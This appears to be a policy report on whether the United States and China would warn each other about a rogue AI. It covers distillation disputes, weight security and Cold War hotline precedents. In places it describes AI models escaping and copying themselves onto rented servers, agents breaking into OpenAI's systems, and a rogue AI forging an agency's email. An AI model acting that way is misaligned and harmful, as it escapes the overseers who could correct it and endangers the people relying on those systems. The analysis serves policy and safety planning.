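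A copy of a model on a Chinese server would be most valuable to Chinese developers if the model had not been released, because they could not distil it by sending it questions. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. American officials would therefore be most reluctant to warn China about the most advanced models, which are probably also the most likely to escape.

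But Chinese technicians may find the weights anyway. In most cases Washington should probably send the warning and accept the loss, since a file in a Chinese laboratory is less urgent than a system spreading by itself. Some American officials would disagree, particularly if they expected the Chinese army to use the model. They would count the loss of the weights as a very large harm from disclosure in the decision rule for warnings.

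### What the United States has alleged

When American officials accused Chinese companies of "theft" in 2026, they were referring to distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. The original weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can block the accounts sending the questions.

The best-known accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Six days later, Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from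 Anthropic*. Researchers also complained about the lack of evidence, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Moonshot had already denied it. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said on 21 July that K3's improvement came from original architecture. It also says that Dean Ball of OpenAI, while attacking Moonshot for releasing the weights, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

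Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, mocked the timing, writing that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so building a leading model in 15 days must be a Guinness record (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 is dated 9 June, however, which makes the gap about five weeks. That still seems too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch, but developers can add distilled answers in the last stages of training, which take far less time.

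On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, said the Chinese government was probably aware, and stated that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. At least one passage is odd, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later in 2025.

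Anthropic's more detailed report, published two days later, attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Moonshot's had more than 23 million. The companies reached Claude through resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's earlier *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one such network with more than 20,000 accounts at a time.

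But Anthropic's September report offers little support for the claim about Fable and K3. It describes only one distillation case involving Fable, in which Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, gave up because of Fable's safeguards. The campaigns it describes mostly targeted the older Opus models. The agencies may have had other sources, and Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers from a reseller without Anthropic tracing the sale.

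On 27 July China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) called the accusations baseless and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET points out that the ministry denied the practice while describing it as common in both countries. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral method, threatened countermeasures against any American action, and offered to discuss AI risks in talks between the two governments (Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026)). The Foreign Ministry also rejected the accusations and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to TNW's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

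Anthropic has strong evidence that Chinese companies distilled Claude, because its servers received the requests and it describes the methods and accounts in detail. The evidence that Fable shaped K3 is weak so far. Neither the agencies' accusations nor Anthropic's are evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

### How distillation would affect a warning

If a Chinese model distilled from an American one escaped, China would be the originating state. The distilled model has its own weights, so the American model's fingerprint would not match, and American test results would be only a rough guide. Anthropic found that a distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little related to them, while Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Washington could, and probably should, warn Beijing about such a model without mentioning where its training data came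 from.

Distillation has also made it harder to know which model is acting. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. A rogue agent that appeared to be running on Kimi might therefore be running on Claude. A government that had already blamed China would be embarrassed, but Anthropic could cut the agent off.

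The dispute may also make Chinese engineers distrust American technical advice. The three agencies recommended that American companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. Chinese officials who had read that could reasonably wonder whether American instructions for containing a rogue model were accurate. Chen reported for Reuters that Washington wanted to raise distillation in the same talks as AI-directed cyberattacks, so the officials arranging warnings may also be exchanging accusations about distillation.

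### How well companies protect their weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is still the usual starting point. It identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that the highest level was not achievable at the time.

Companies have since improved their defences, mainly against less capable thieves. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 and listed more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and its policy did not promise protection against a state that specifically targeted the company. In an independent assessment that spring, the consultancy Gladstone AI found American AI data centres vulnerable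 to Chinese espionage.

Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, this slows down theft. At one byte per weight, a model as large as Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes. If thieves could move only 10 megabytes a second without setting off an alarm, copying it would take more than three days.

In 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). This does not mean they could have taken the weights, but it does mean that a developer has to guard against its own models as well as spies and dishonest employees. A model may already be working inside the network it would need to attack.

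### The theft in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how a state might steal a model's weights. In early 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to copy the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company, in pieces from many servers in less than two hours. An AI that monitors network traffic detects the theft, and the company tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, but they do little damage. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

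The scenario shows how a theft could spoil a later warning, though it is a thought experiment and not evidence that such a theft will happen. In it, each government is treating the other's AI programme as a target within weeks. When an American successor model turns out to have aims of its own, the public learns of it from a leak to a newspaper.

One objection is that China may not need to steal weights. Moonshot produced a strong model without any known theft, while the scenario relies on theft to keep the Chinese developer close behind. Stolen weights also lose value as new models appear, and a thief needs many chips to use them. Limits on outgoing data could block the scenario's method of theft, although a patient insider might find another. The timetable, which critics call too fast, matters less here because a theft in 2029 would create the same difficulties for a warning.

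### Models that anyone may download

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download and run it. If a copy went rogue, a government could warn its rival without admitting a theft or revealing a secret model. Engineers in both countries could download and test the same weights within hours.

But Moonshot would not know who had started the copy or how they had retrained it, and could not shut it down. Beijing could truthfully reply that an unknown person had misused a free product. OpenAI and Washington would be in the same position if someone misused a copy of gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models.

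A rogue copy of K3 could also be harder to find. A stolen, secret model on a rented server is a clear sign that something is wrong, but a copy of K3 there probably belongs to an ordinary customer. Investigators would have to look for suspicious behaviour, such as payments from stolen accounts, because they could learn very little from the weights.

An American warning about a Chinese open-weight model might look like an excuse to ban it. MOFCOM's July statement cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged Washington not to cut off access to such models. A warning that listed servers and did not comment on the model's licence would be easier for China to accept.

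### Could a government warn without confessing?

The simplest solution is for the warning not to say who stole what. This works well if criminals stole the weights, and it could also help a government that had lost control of a stolen copy, provided the recipient agreed to deal with the servers first and the theft later. It would not hide the theft for long, because American engineers might recognise the model within hours of examining the servers. But the sender would gain a short time when neither side had to respond publicly.

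Immunity would go further. The United States already waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent violations of aviation rules, so that others can learn from them. The waiver does not cover crimes, and stealing weights is deliberate. A blanket pardon would also encourage theft, since a thief who lost control of the AI could escape punishment by sending a warning.

A narrower promise might work better. The recipient could agree not to use the warning itself as evidence or as grounds for sanctions, but remain free to act on anything it learned independently. Beijing would still have to trust Congress, American prosecutors and the next president to respect the arrangement, and the threats of sanctions and countermeasures in 2026 suggest there is little such trust. Even if the promise were kept, the developer would start looking for the flaw in its security.

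A go-between could pass on a warning without revealing who sent it. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, has sounded out Chinese officials about American proposals, according to Chen. TNW reports that Mundie has also pitched, on his own behalf, a joint framework for monitoring AI agents in real time. Someone in that position can help governments reach an agreement, but would be a slow and fragile channel for sending an urgent list of servers.

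A technical body in a third country could do more if American and Chinese developers deposited fingerprints of their secret models with it in advance. A cloud company that found a suspicious file would submit the file's fingerprint, and the body would say only whether it matched a dangerous model. Neither government would have to reveal whose model it was. The method would miss altered copies, and the body would need staff on call around the clock and the trust of both countries. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve with only two rival countries involved. If a message from Singapore listed servers in Shanghai that were running a secret American model, Beijing would guess who was behind the message.

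None of these arrangements would stop Beijing from keeping a model that had copied itself to China. Washington could only reduce its potential losses, by making escapes less likely and by deciding beforehand which models it would rather have under China's control than under no one's.

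## What did Washington and Moscow agree to tell each other?

American and Soviet leaders once faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons. An accident with a missile could look like the start of an attack, so each government had a reason to explain its accidents quickly to the other, even though it hid nearly everything else about its forces. Starting in 1963, they signed a series of agreements about such messages. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of war by misunderstanding without requiring anyone to give up weapons.

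Some of the agreements set up a communication line, and others require a government to send a message. With only a line, a government can stay silent without breaking a promise, and the American agency that found the rented servers could still make every argument for secrecy.

A rule makes silence more damaging to a government, but only if its rival is likely to notice. In the earlier example where g was 0.2, a warning would have gained the government 10 units and lost it 20, so it kept quiet. Suppose it had promised to warn and would face a penalty if its rival discovered that it had broken the promise. The penalty would have to exceed 20 units for officials to send the warning if they saw an even chance of discovery, and 100 units if they saw a one-in-ten chance. A rule can also make warning less damaging, because a message that both sides expect is less of a confession, and the official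 who sends it is following an instruction rather than volunteering a secret.

| Agreement | When a message is due | Judgement left to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Never | Complete |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | After a nuclear accident or an unexplained warning signal that could create a risk of nuclear war; before some missile launches | Large for accidents, small for launches |
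| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Before activities at sea that endanger ships or aircraft | Moderate |
| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | When relations involve a risk of nuclear conflict | Large |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours before any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | Almost none |

### The hotline

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how slowly messages moved between Washington and Moscow. American staff needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode the first settlement offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Soviet diplomats in Washington depended on a messenger from the telegraph company. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that he prayed the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

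The economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, proposed a direct line to American officials in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Washington formally proposed one to Moscow in April 1962, but the talks stalled until the crisis had shown why it was needed. The two governments signed the agreement in June 1963. They chose a teletype, which prints written messages, because a telephone call between frightened leaders could produce outbursts, hasty decisions and mistranslations. Each side promised to keep the line working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send any.

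Four years later, neither superpower used the hotline for more than three weeks as a war approached. On 12 May 1967 the Soviet leadership gave Egypt false information that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Egypt then expelled UN peacekeepers and closed a strait that Israel depended on. On the morning of 5 June, the day Israel attacked, Premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first substantive message since the hotline opened, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the outbreak of the war. He and President Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, and Kosygin began all but one of the exchanges.

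President Lyndon Johnson began that one on 8 June, after Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The Sixth Fleet ordered eight armed planes towards the ship. Moscow might have taken them for an American intervention in the war, so Washington explained them. The documents published with Martin's *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet* (1967) show how it did so, in Washington time:

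| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:00 | The attack begins |
| 10:15 | A State Department official telephones the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington, says that an unknown attacker has torpedoed a US ship, and explains the planes |
| 10:45 | Washington learns that Israel attacked the ship by mistake |
| 11:00 | The official calls again to name Israel |
| 11:17 | Johnson's hotline message leaves Washington |
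| 11:24 | Moscow receives it |
| 12:20 | Kosygin replies that he has passed the message to Egypt's president, Nasser |

Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, later called this "a very successful use of the hot line" and said it had made a big impression on the Russians, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

Washington sent its first warning before it knew who was responsible, then named the attacker 45 minutes later. A government that has found a rogue AI of unknown origin could do the same. Johnson also kept the Liberty's intelligence work secret by calling it an "auxiliary ship." An ordinary telephone call to a diplomat conveyed the news an hour before the hotline did, but the hotline carried a direct statement from the president to the premier.

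The message was not entirely accurate. Johnson said that investigation was the planes' "sole purpose", but the fleet commander had authorised the pilots to use force to protect the Liberty. An NSA history records that his carrier pilots were first told to "destroy or drive off" anyone clearly attacking the ship. He had also recalled the strike planes at 10:40, more than half an hour before the message went out. If Soviet listeners had overheard the original order, they might have trusted the next message less. Kosygin misread the ship's name and wrote of a "Liberty type ship". Small errors like these are likely in any message that officials write within hours of an accident.

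An exchange earlier that week shows why a recipient might believe such a message. Soviet media had accused the United States of taking part in Israel's attacks. Johnson told Kosygin on 6 June that the Soviets knew where the American aircraft carriers were. The Soviet leadership then checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that American planes had not joined the fighting, and Soviet media stopped making the accusation. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, as Simon and Simon point out, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had privately dropped.

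The hotline was also faster than the governments using it. On the night of 5 June the Soviet leadership decided to demand a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal, but took about ten hours to send the message. Later on 6 June the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations agreed to a ceasefire without any withdrawal. Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted the terms Moscow preferred, and attributed the outcome to a Soviet "communications problem".

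The agreement did not restrict the hotline to reassurance. On 10 June Kosygin used it to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson answered calmly, the two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the fighting ended. A Soviet intelligence officer had meanwhile arranged a lunch to find out informally how the Americans would respond to an intervention, but it took place too late to affect the outcome. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, partly because leaders using it can make decisions before information from slower sources reaches them.

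Soviet leaders used the hotline in much the same way during the next Arab–Israeli war. *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, which Washington received on 23 October 1973, was about a ceasefire that was breaking down. Nixon replied 34 minutes later that he understood the Egyptians had broken it, but promised to insist that Israel respect it. The next day Brezhnev sent what the U.S. State Department's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* describes as another hotline message. He proposed that both countries send troops to Egypt, and said that Moscow might have to consider acting alone if Washington refused. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces. Four months earlier the two governments had signed an agreement to begin "urgent consultations" whenever they risked a nuclear conflict. They did consult in October, in the sense that they exchanged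 messages, but one of Brezhnev's included a threat.

### A duty to report accidents

The closest parallel to a rule about rogue AI is the Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971. It grew out of the first talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, where both delegations were worried about accidental war. The text appears in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*.

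Article 2 requires the two governments to notify each other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 requires immediate notice when missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when something seems to be interfering with those systems or their communications, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments are to use mainly the hotline for urgent messages.

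Article 3 requires the country that detects the danger to warn the other. If American radar detected an unidentified object, Washington could not stay silent on the grounds that the object was not American. The nuclear accident convention of 1986 contains no such duty. An AI agreement modelled on Article 3 would require Washington to tell Beijing about the rented servers whether the model was American, Chinese or of unknown origin. Article 2 is also useful because it covers "unexplained" incidents, so a government need not establish the cause before it reports.

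The weak point is the condition that the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each government decides whether its own secret incidents meet that condition, and the agreement provides for no inspectors or court. Under Article 5, each side "may inform" the other of lesser nuclear incidents, or ask for information, when it thinks this is warranted, but it does not have to. A rogue AI that had rented a hundred servers and harmed nobody would probably fall under an equivalent of Article 5, and a government that wanted to stay silent could keep treating it as a lesser incident for some time.

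It is not publicly known whether either government has ever given notice under Article 2 or 3. Most hotline messages remain secret, and Simon and Simon wrote in 2017 that scholars had ready access only to the ones from 1967. There is no sign that Moscow invoked the 1971 agreement when it told Washington about the submarine K-219.

The Soviet Union apparently never notified the United States of a well-known false alarm in 1983, though notice was arguably due. On 26 September, the Soviet warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alarm, and there were no missiles. The false alarm clearly could have created a risk of war, though a Soviet lawyer might have argued that the system had "identified" the objects, if wrongly. Telling Washington would have revealed that Soviet satellites could mistake something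 harmless for an attack. Someone would also have had to report the error to an official with the authority to notify Washington, at a time when Soviet leaders feared a first strike.

Article 4, on planned missile launches, is the part of the agreement that the two governments certainly used. At first it covered only launches that went beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country. As the Federation of American Scientists explains, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea added public notices of launches that could endanger ships or aircraft, and the 1988 agreement filled the remaining gaps. Since then each side has had to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, so officials no longer have to decide whether a particular launch might worry the other side. Each announcement must give the planned date, the launch area and the area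 of impact.

### Rules for two navies

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and their ships and aircraft made threatening moves at close range. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

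Most of its provisions concern behaviour, and Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the main ones. Ships must not disrupt the other side's formations, simulate attacks on its ships or shine lights at their bridges. Ships on surveillance duty must keep a safe distance. Crews must use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre close together, and must tell nearby ships when submarines are exercising. Each side also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. If an incident occurs, the navies exchange information through the naval attachés in each other's capitals. Their representatives also meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

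The agreement has a reputation for making dangerous encounters rarer. Its effect is hard to isolate because relations between the two countries were improving when they signed it.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) outlasted the Soviet Union and was still in force in January 2020, according to a list compiled by Russia Matters. Soviet ships broke its rules in 1983 during the search for a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down, but neither side abandoned the agreement. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recalls American and Russian delegations drinking vodka together on the fortieth anniversary in 2012, but predicts no similar celebration of the fiftieth, with Russia at war in Ukraine.

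One likely reason is that sailors made the agreement for their own use. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate it, because the discussion was practical and drew little political attention. Both navies also had crews at risk, and a captain who rammed an opponent's ship could sink his own. Officers could complain to one another about a dangerous manoeuvre without starting a dispute between national leaders.

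The yearly review may be the most useful feature to copy for AI, because it could reveal when one side had failed to warn the other. If American and Chinese technical staff met every year to go through known incidents, each side could ask the other what it had known and when. Some answers would be evasive, but officials who expected to be asked would have another reason to send a warning.

### Routine traffic

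Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner came up with the idea for the next line of communication. In 1983 their working group proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, stay in contact during a case of nuclear terrorism, and discuss each side's nuclear doctrine. The centres that opened in April 1988 had a narrower role. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), CIA reports from the negotiations show that the Americans suggested various roles, but the Soviets insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

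The 1987 *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* requires the centres to send notices of missile launches under the agreements of 1971 and 1972, and lets the parties add to the list of required notices. Each side may also send other messages "at its own discretion as a display of good will". In its commentary on the agreement, the U.S. State Department says the centres have no crisis-management role. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry.

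The two centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. The American centre now handles notices for 13 treaties and agreements and communicates with more than 50 other countries and organisations besides Russia. Staff test the line to Moscow every two hours with a person at each end. Figures that its director gave to Gottemoeller and Zhukov show how far required notices outnumber the rest:

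| Type of notice, 2017–2022 | Sent and received |
|---|---|
| New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons | 12,892 |
| Service and miscellaneous messages | 76 |
| Cybersecurity, with Russia and with other European states | 26 |

Discretionary messages are rare, but one mattered after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States raised the alert level of its forces and the military link in the Pentagon was down. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the centre to tell Moscow about the change and to say that it was "not directed at Russia". The line, which clerks used every day for routine messages, was working when officials suddenly needed it for this one.

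The routine also continued when relations were very bad. In 2022, the year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia sent 891 notices under New START and the United States sent 1,182. Moscow suspended the treaty in February 2023, but Washington kept sending notices voluntarily until June. Both governments said they would continue to announce missile launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov stress that officials have authorised such notices in advance, so nobody senior has to approve each one. They suspect this would be difficult for the Chinese government, which is used to supervising its communications from above. But China has some experience of this, since it exchanges military data with Russia under border agreements of 1996 and 1997, and the two countries have a separate agreement on launch notices.

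### The notice that went missing

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from an island off northern Norway. They had told the Russian Foreign Ministry beforehand, as they usually did. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the Defence Ministry or the warning radar crews. When the radars detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. He and his top commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases from which they could order a nuclear attack.

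Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have arrived if Norway and Russia had sent it through the Russian risk reduction centre. That is plausible, because the centre is inside the Defence Ministry, so the message would have had to pass through one fewer ministry. But it would still have had to get from the centre to the radar crews, and nobody can test what would have happened.

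The case shows that a warning can fail even when it is sent properly, as Norway's was. Suppose Washington sent Beijing's Foreign Ministry a list of servers on a Friday evening, and the ministry passed it to the Cyberspace Administration on Monday. The American government would have kept its promise, but the AI would have had the whole weekend to act. The two governments could find such faults with little effort by occasionally sending a harmless test list and timing how long it takes to reach the cloud companies.

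### A line for cyber incidents

In 2013 the United States and Russia adapted these arrangements to cyber threats. A White House fact sheet, which Russia Matters quotes, said the aim was to reduce the chance that "a misunderstood cyber incident" could cause a crisis. The two countries' computer emergency teams would send each other technical signs of threats to critical systems. The risk reduction centres, already staffed around the clock, would carry messages about incidents. The two governments also set up a working group on the subject.

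This was close to what a warning about a rogue AI would need. Poor relations weakened it almost at once. The governments suspended the working group after the Ukraine crisis began in 2014, though the centres continued to exchange a few cyber notices.

The best-known cyber message between the two governments was a threat President Obama sent President Putin in October 2016, warning him against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Accounts differ on how he sent it. Russia Matters says he used the leaders' hotline, while some press reports at the time described the cyber channel run through the risk reduction centres. Either way, Washington was accusing Moscow rather than alerting it to a danger neither side wanted. Chinese officials who know this history may wonder whether an incident line with Washington would mostly carry complaints.

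### How far the comparison holds

The owners of ships and missiles could control them. If a Soviet destroyer came too close, the Soviet navy could order its captain to turn away. Article 2 of the 1971 agreement relies on the same kind of control, because it requires the owner of a weapon to make it safe. The developer of a rogue AI does not have that control. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a missile launched by accident, which its owner cannot call back. The owner could only tell the other side where the missile was going and try to convince them that nobody had meant to attack.

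Both sides could also see ships and missiles for themselves. Kosygin could check Johnson's claim about the carriers because Soviet ships were nearby, and each country's satellites and radars would reveal a launch that the other had not announced. A government that lied or stayed silent therefore risked being caught. A rogue AI on rented servers is much harder to see, so a government that knew of one could more safely say nothing. This difficulty matters less when Washington does send a warning, because Chinese engineers can check it by inspecting the servers at the addresses on the list.

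A larger difference is that nearly all the successful messages between Washington and Moscow were requests for restraint. Moscow only had to leave the planes over the Liberty alone and, in 2001, ignore an American alert. The recipient of a warning about a rogue AI would have to find machines, cut off customers and perhaps shut down part of a data centre, at its own expense and on a rival's word. The hotline's record offers little evidence about how governments respond to requests like that.

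Missiles also belonged to governments, which could announce a launch because their own forces had planned it. Private companies build most advanced AI, and nobody plans a loss of control. An AI developer is more like the Norwegian scientists of 1995, who had to rely on officials to pass on their message, than like the missile forces.

Ruhl argues that the precedents still apply. Like nuclear technology, AI is promising but prone to accidents, and prevention will sometimes fail, so governments need a way to respond when it does. Ruhl proposes that the United States and China sign an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 agreement. It could use a new or existing communications line, cover civilian as well as military systems, and include advance notice of major training runs or new AI-enabled weapons, much as the 1971 agreement covered planned launches. In one of Ruhl's scenarios,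 which is close to the case of the rented servers, China learns that another country's most advanced AI is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and has perhaps minutes to work with Washington.

Other proposals draw on the 1972 naval agreement. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a similar agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, developed the idea with money from a fund that Ruhl manages. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model for managing US–China competition. Such an agreement would fit military drones better than rogue AI. A drone has an owner and a position, and a navy can agree to keep it away from other ships. A rogue AI would not follow rules that two governments had negotiated,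 so the parts of the 1972 agreement worth borrowing are the contacts between specialists and the yearly review.

Ruhl acknowledges that the effectiveness of hotlines is hard to measure and that a line is useless if nobody answers it, which has been a problem between Washington and Beijing. The precedents are most clearly useful for the mechanics of sending a message. The 1987 agreement, for example, had each side deliver the line's encryption keys through its embassy. A rogue AI with stolen credentials could send Beijing a convincing email in an American agency's name, telling it to shut down the wrong servers, but it would have much more trouble forging a message on a separate line whose keys were delivered by hand.

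The precedents can also help in drafting an AI rule. Article 3 shows that rivals can accept a duty that falls on whoever detects a danger, and the launch notices show that they comply more reliably when a duty requires little judgment. A similar AI rule would need a trigger as clear as a launch, such as a developer ordering a shutdown and finding an hour later that copies are still running on machines in the other country. That trigger would be hard to dispute, but it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know for several days that there was anything to shut down.

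## When have governments warned rivals of a danger from a third party?

Nearly all the Cold War messages concerned forces that Washington or Moscow commanded. Neither the United States nor China would command a rogue AI, so in that respect it is more like a terrorist group that threatens both countries, or debris heading for a satellite. Rivals have warned each other about both dangers, sometimes when relations were very bad.

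### Russia's message about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, 2011

In March 2011 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) wrote to the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a young man of Chechen background living near Boston. The message described him and his mother as followers of radical Islam and said he was preparing to join underground groups in Russia. The FSB was worried mainly about Russia, and its message gave no target or date and did not mention a plot against Americans.

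The FBI looked into Tsarnaev, found no link to terrorism and closed the inquiry after about three months. On 15 April 2013 he and his younger brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. In a review, inspectors general faulted the FBI for not assessing him more thoroughly but did not say that doing so would have prevented the bombing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report faults FBI work before Boston Marathon attack* (2014).

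According to AP's *Russia withheld intel before Boston attack*, the same review found that Russia had withheld some information about the brothers until after the attack. American officials told the press in 2013 that the FSB had recorded a phone call in which Tsarnaev and his mother vaguely discussed jihad. Sharing the recording in 2011 would have revealed whose calls the FSB was listening to. Without it, the FBI had only a rival's unsupported claim about a man who had committed no known crime. The FBI said it asked for more information but received none.

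### The St Petersburg plot, 2017

In December 2017 the CIA told Russia about a group planning attacks in St Petersburg. According to the Kremlin, the plotters meant to set off explosives in Kazan Cathedral and other crowded places. The FSB arrested seven suspects, and on 17 December Putin telephoned President Trump to thank him and the CIA. Putin also promised that Russia would pass on similar information about threats to Americans.

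Putin thanked Trump for another tip about St Petersburg in 2019, according to The Washington Post. These tips are the clearest successes among the terrorism cases, though the only public evidence of how much they helped is what the two governments have said. The United States gave them when it had sanctioned Russia and was investigating its interference in the 2016 election, so a warning can work between governments on poor terms.

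### Kerman, January 2024

On 3 January 2024 two suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman. The victims were attending a ceremony for General Qassem Soleimani, whom an American drone had killed exactly four years earlier. Islamic State claimed responsibility.

CBS News' *Biden administration warned Iran before terror attack that killed over 80* (2024) reports that the United States privately warned Iran a week before the attack. Iran International puts the warning slightly earlier. The Iran Times (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the warning was early enough, and specific enough about the location, that Iran might have used it to stop the attack. American officials would not say how they delivered it. The two governments have no direct diplomatic contact, so American messages to Iran usually go through other countries.

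Iran may have acted on the warning. Iranian officials said that tight security kept the bombers away from Soleimani's tomb, so they blew themselves up outside the cemetery. But Iran would probably have guarded the tomb heavily on the anniversary anyway.

After the warning became public, unnamed Iranian sources denied that Iran had received it. According to *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (Jhaveri, Ganzeveld and colleagues, 2024), an Iranian security official added that any such warning would only have been meant to protect the United States from Iran's response. That reading is ungracious but partly true, since hardliners in Iran did blame Washington and Israel for the bombing, and a prior warning was useful evidence against that accusation.

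### Crocus City Hall, March 2024

Two months later, while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, American officials told the FSB that Islamic State was planning an attack in Moscow. They named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of the city, as a possible target. One official told The Washington Post that the warning also covered a plot against a synagogue. The Americans gave no date but said an attack could come within days, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Warning To Russia Reportedly Named Crocus Concert Hall*.

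The US embassy also alerted Americans in Moscow to avoid large gatherings, "to include concerts", for the next 48 hours. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Embassy in Moscow Warns of 'Imminent' Terrorist Attack* (2024) dates this alert to Thursday 7 March, and the Post puts the private warning one day earlier. *On the Terrorist Attack at the Crocus City Hall in Moscow* (2024), by the American diplomat Brucker, dates the private warning to 7 March and the public alert to 8 March. The Post's dates are probably right, since they match press reports of the embassy's alert.

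Russian officials seem to have taken the warning seriously at first. On 7 March the FSB announced it had prevented an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. A 15-year-old who worked in the Crocus cloakroom said that staff had received instructions on what to do in a terrorist attack and that security checks had become stricter.

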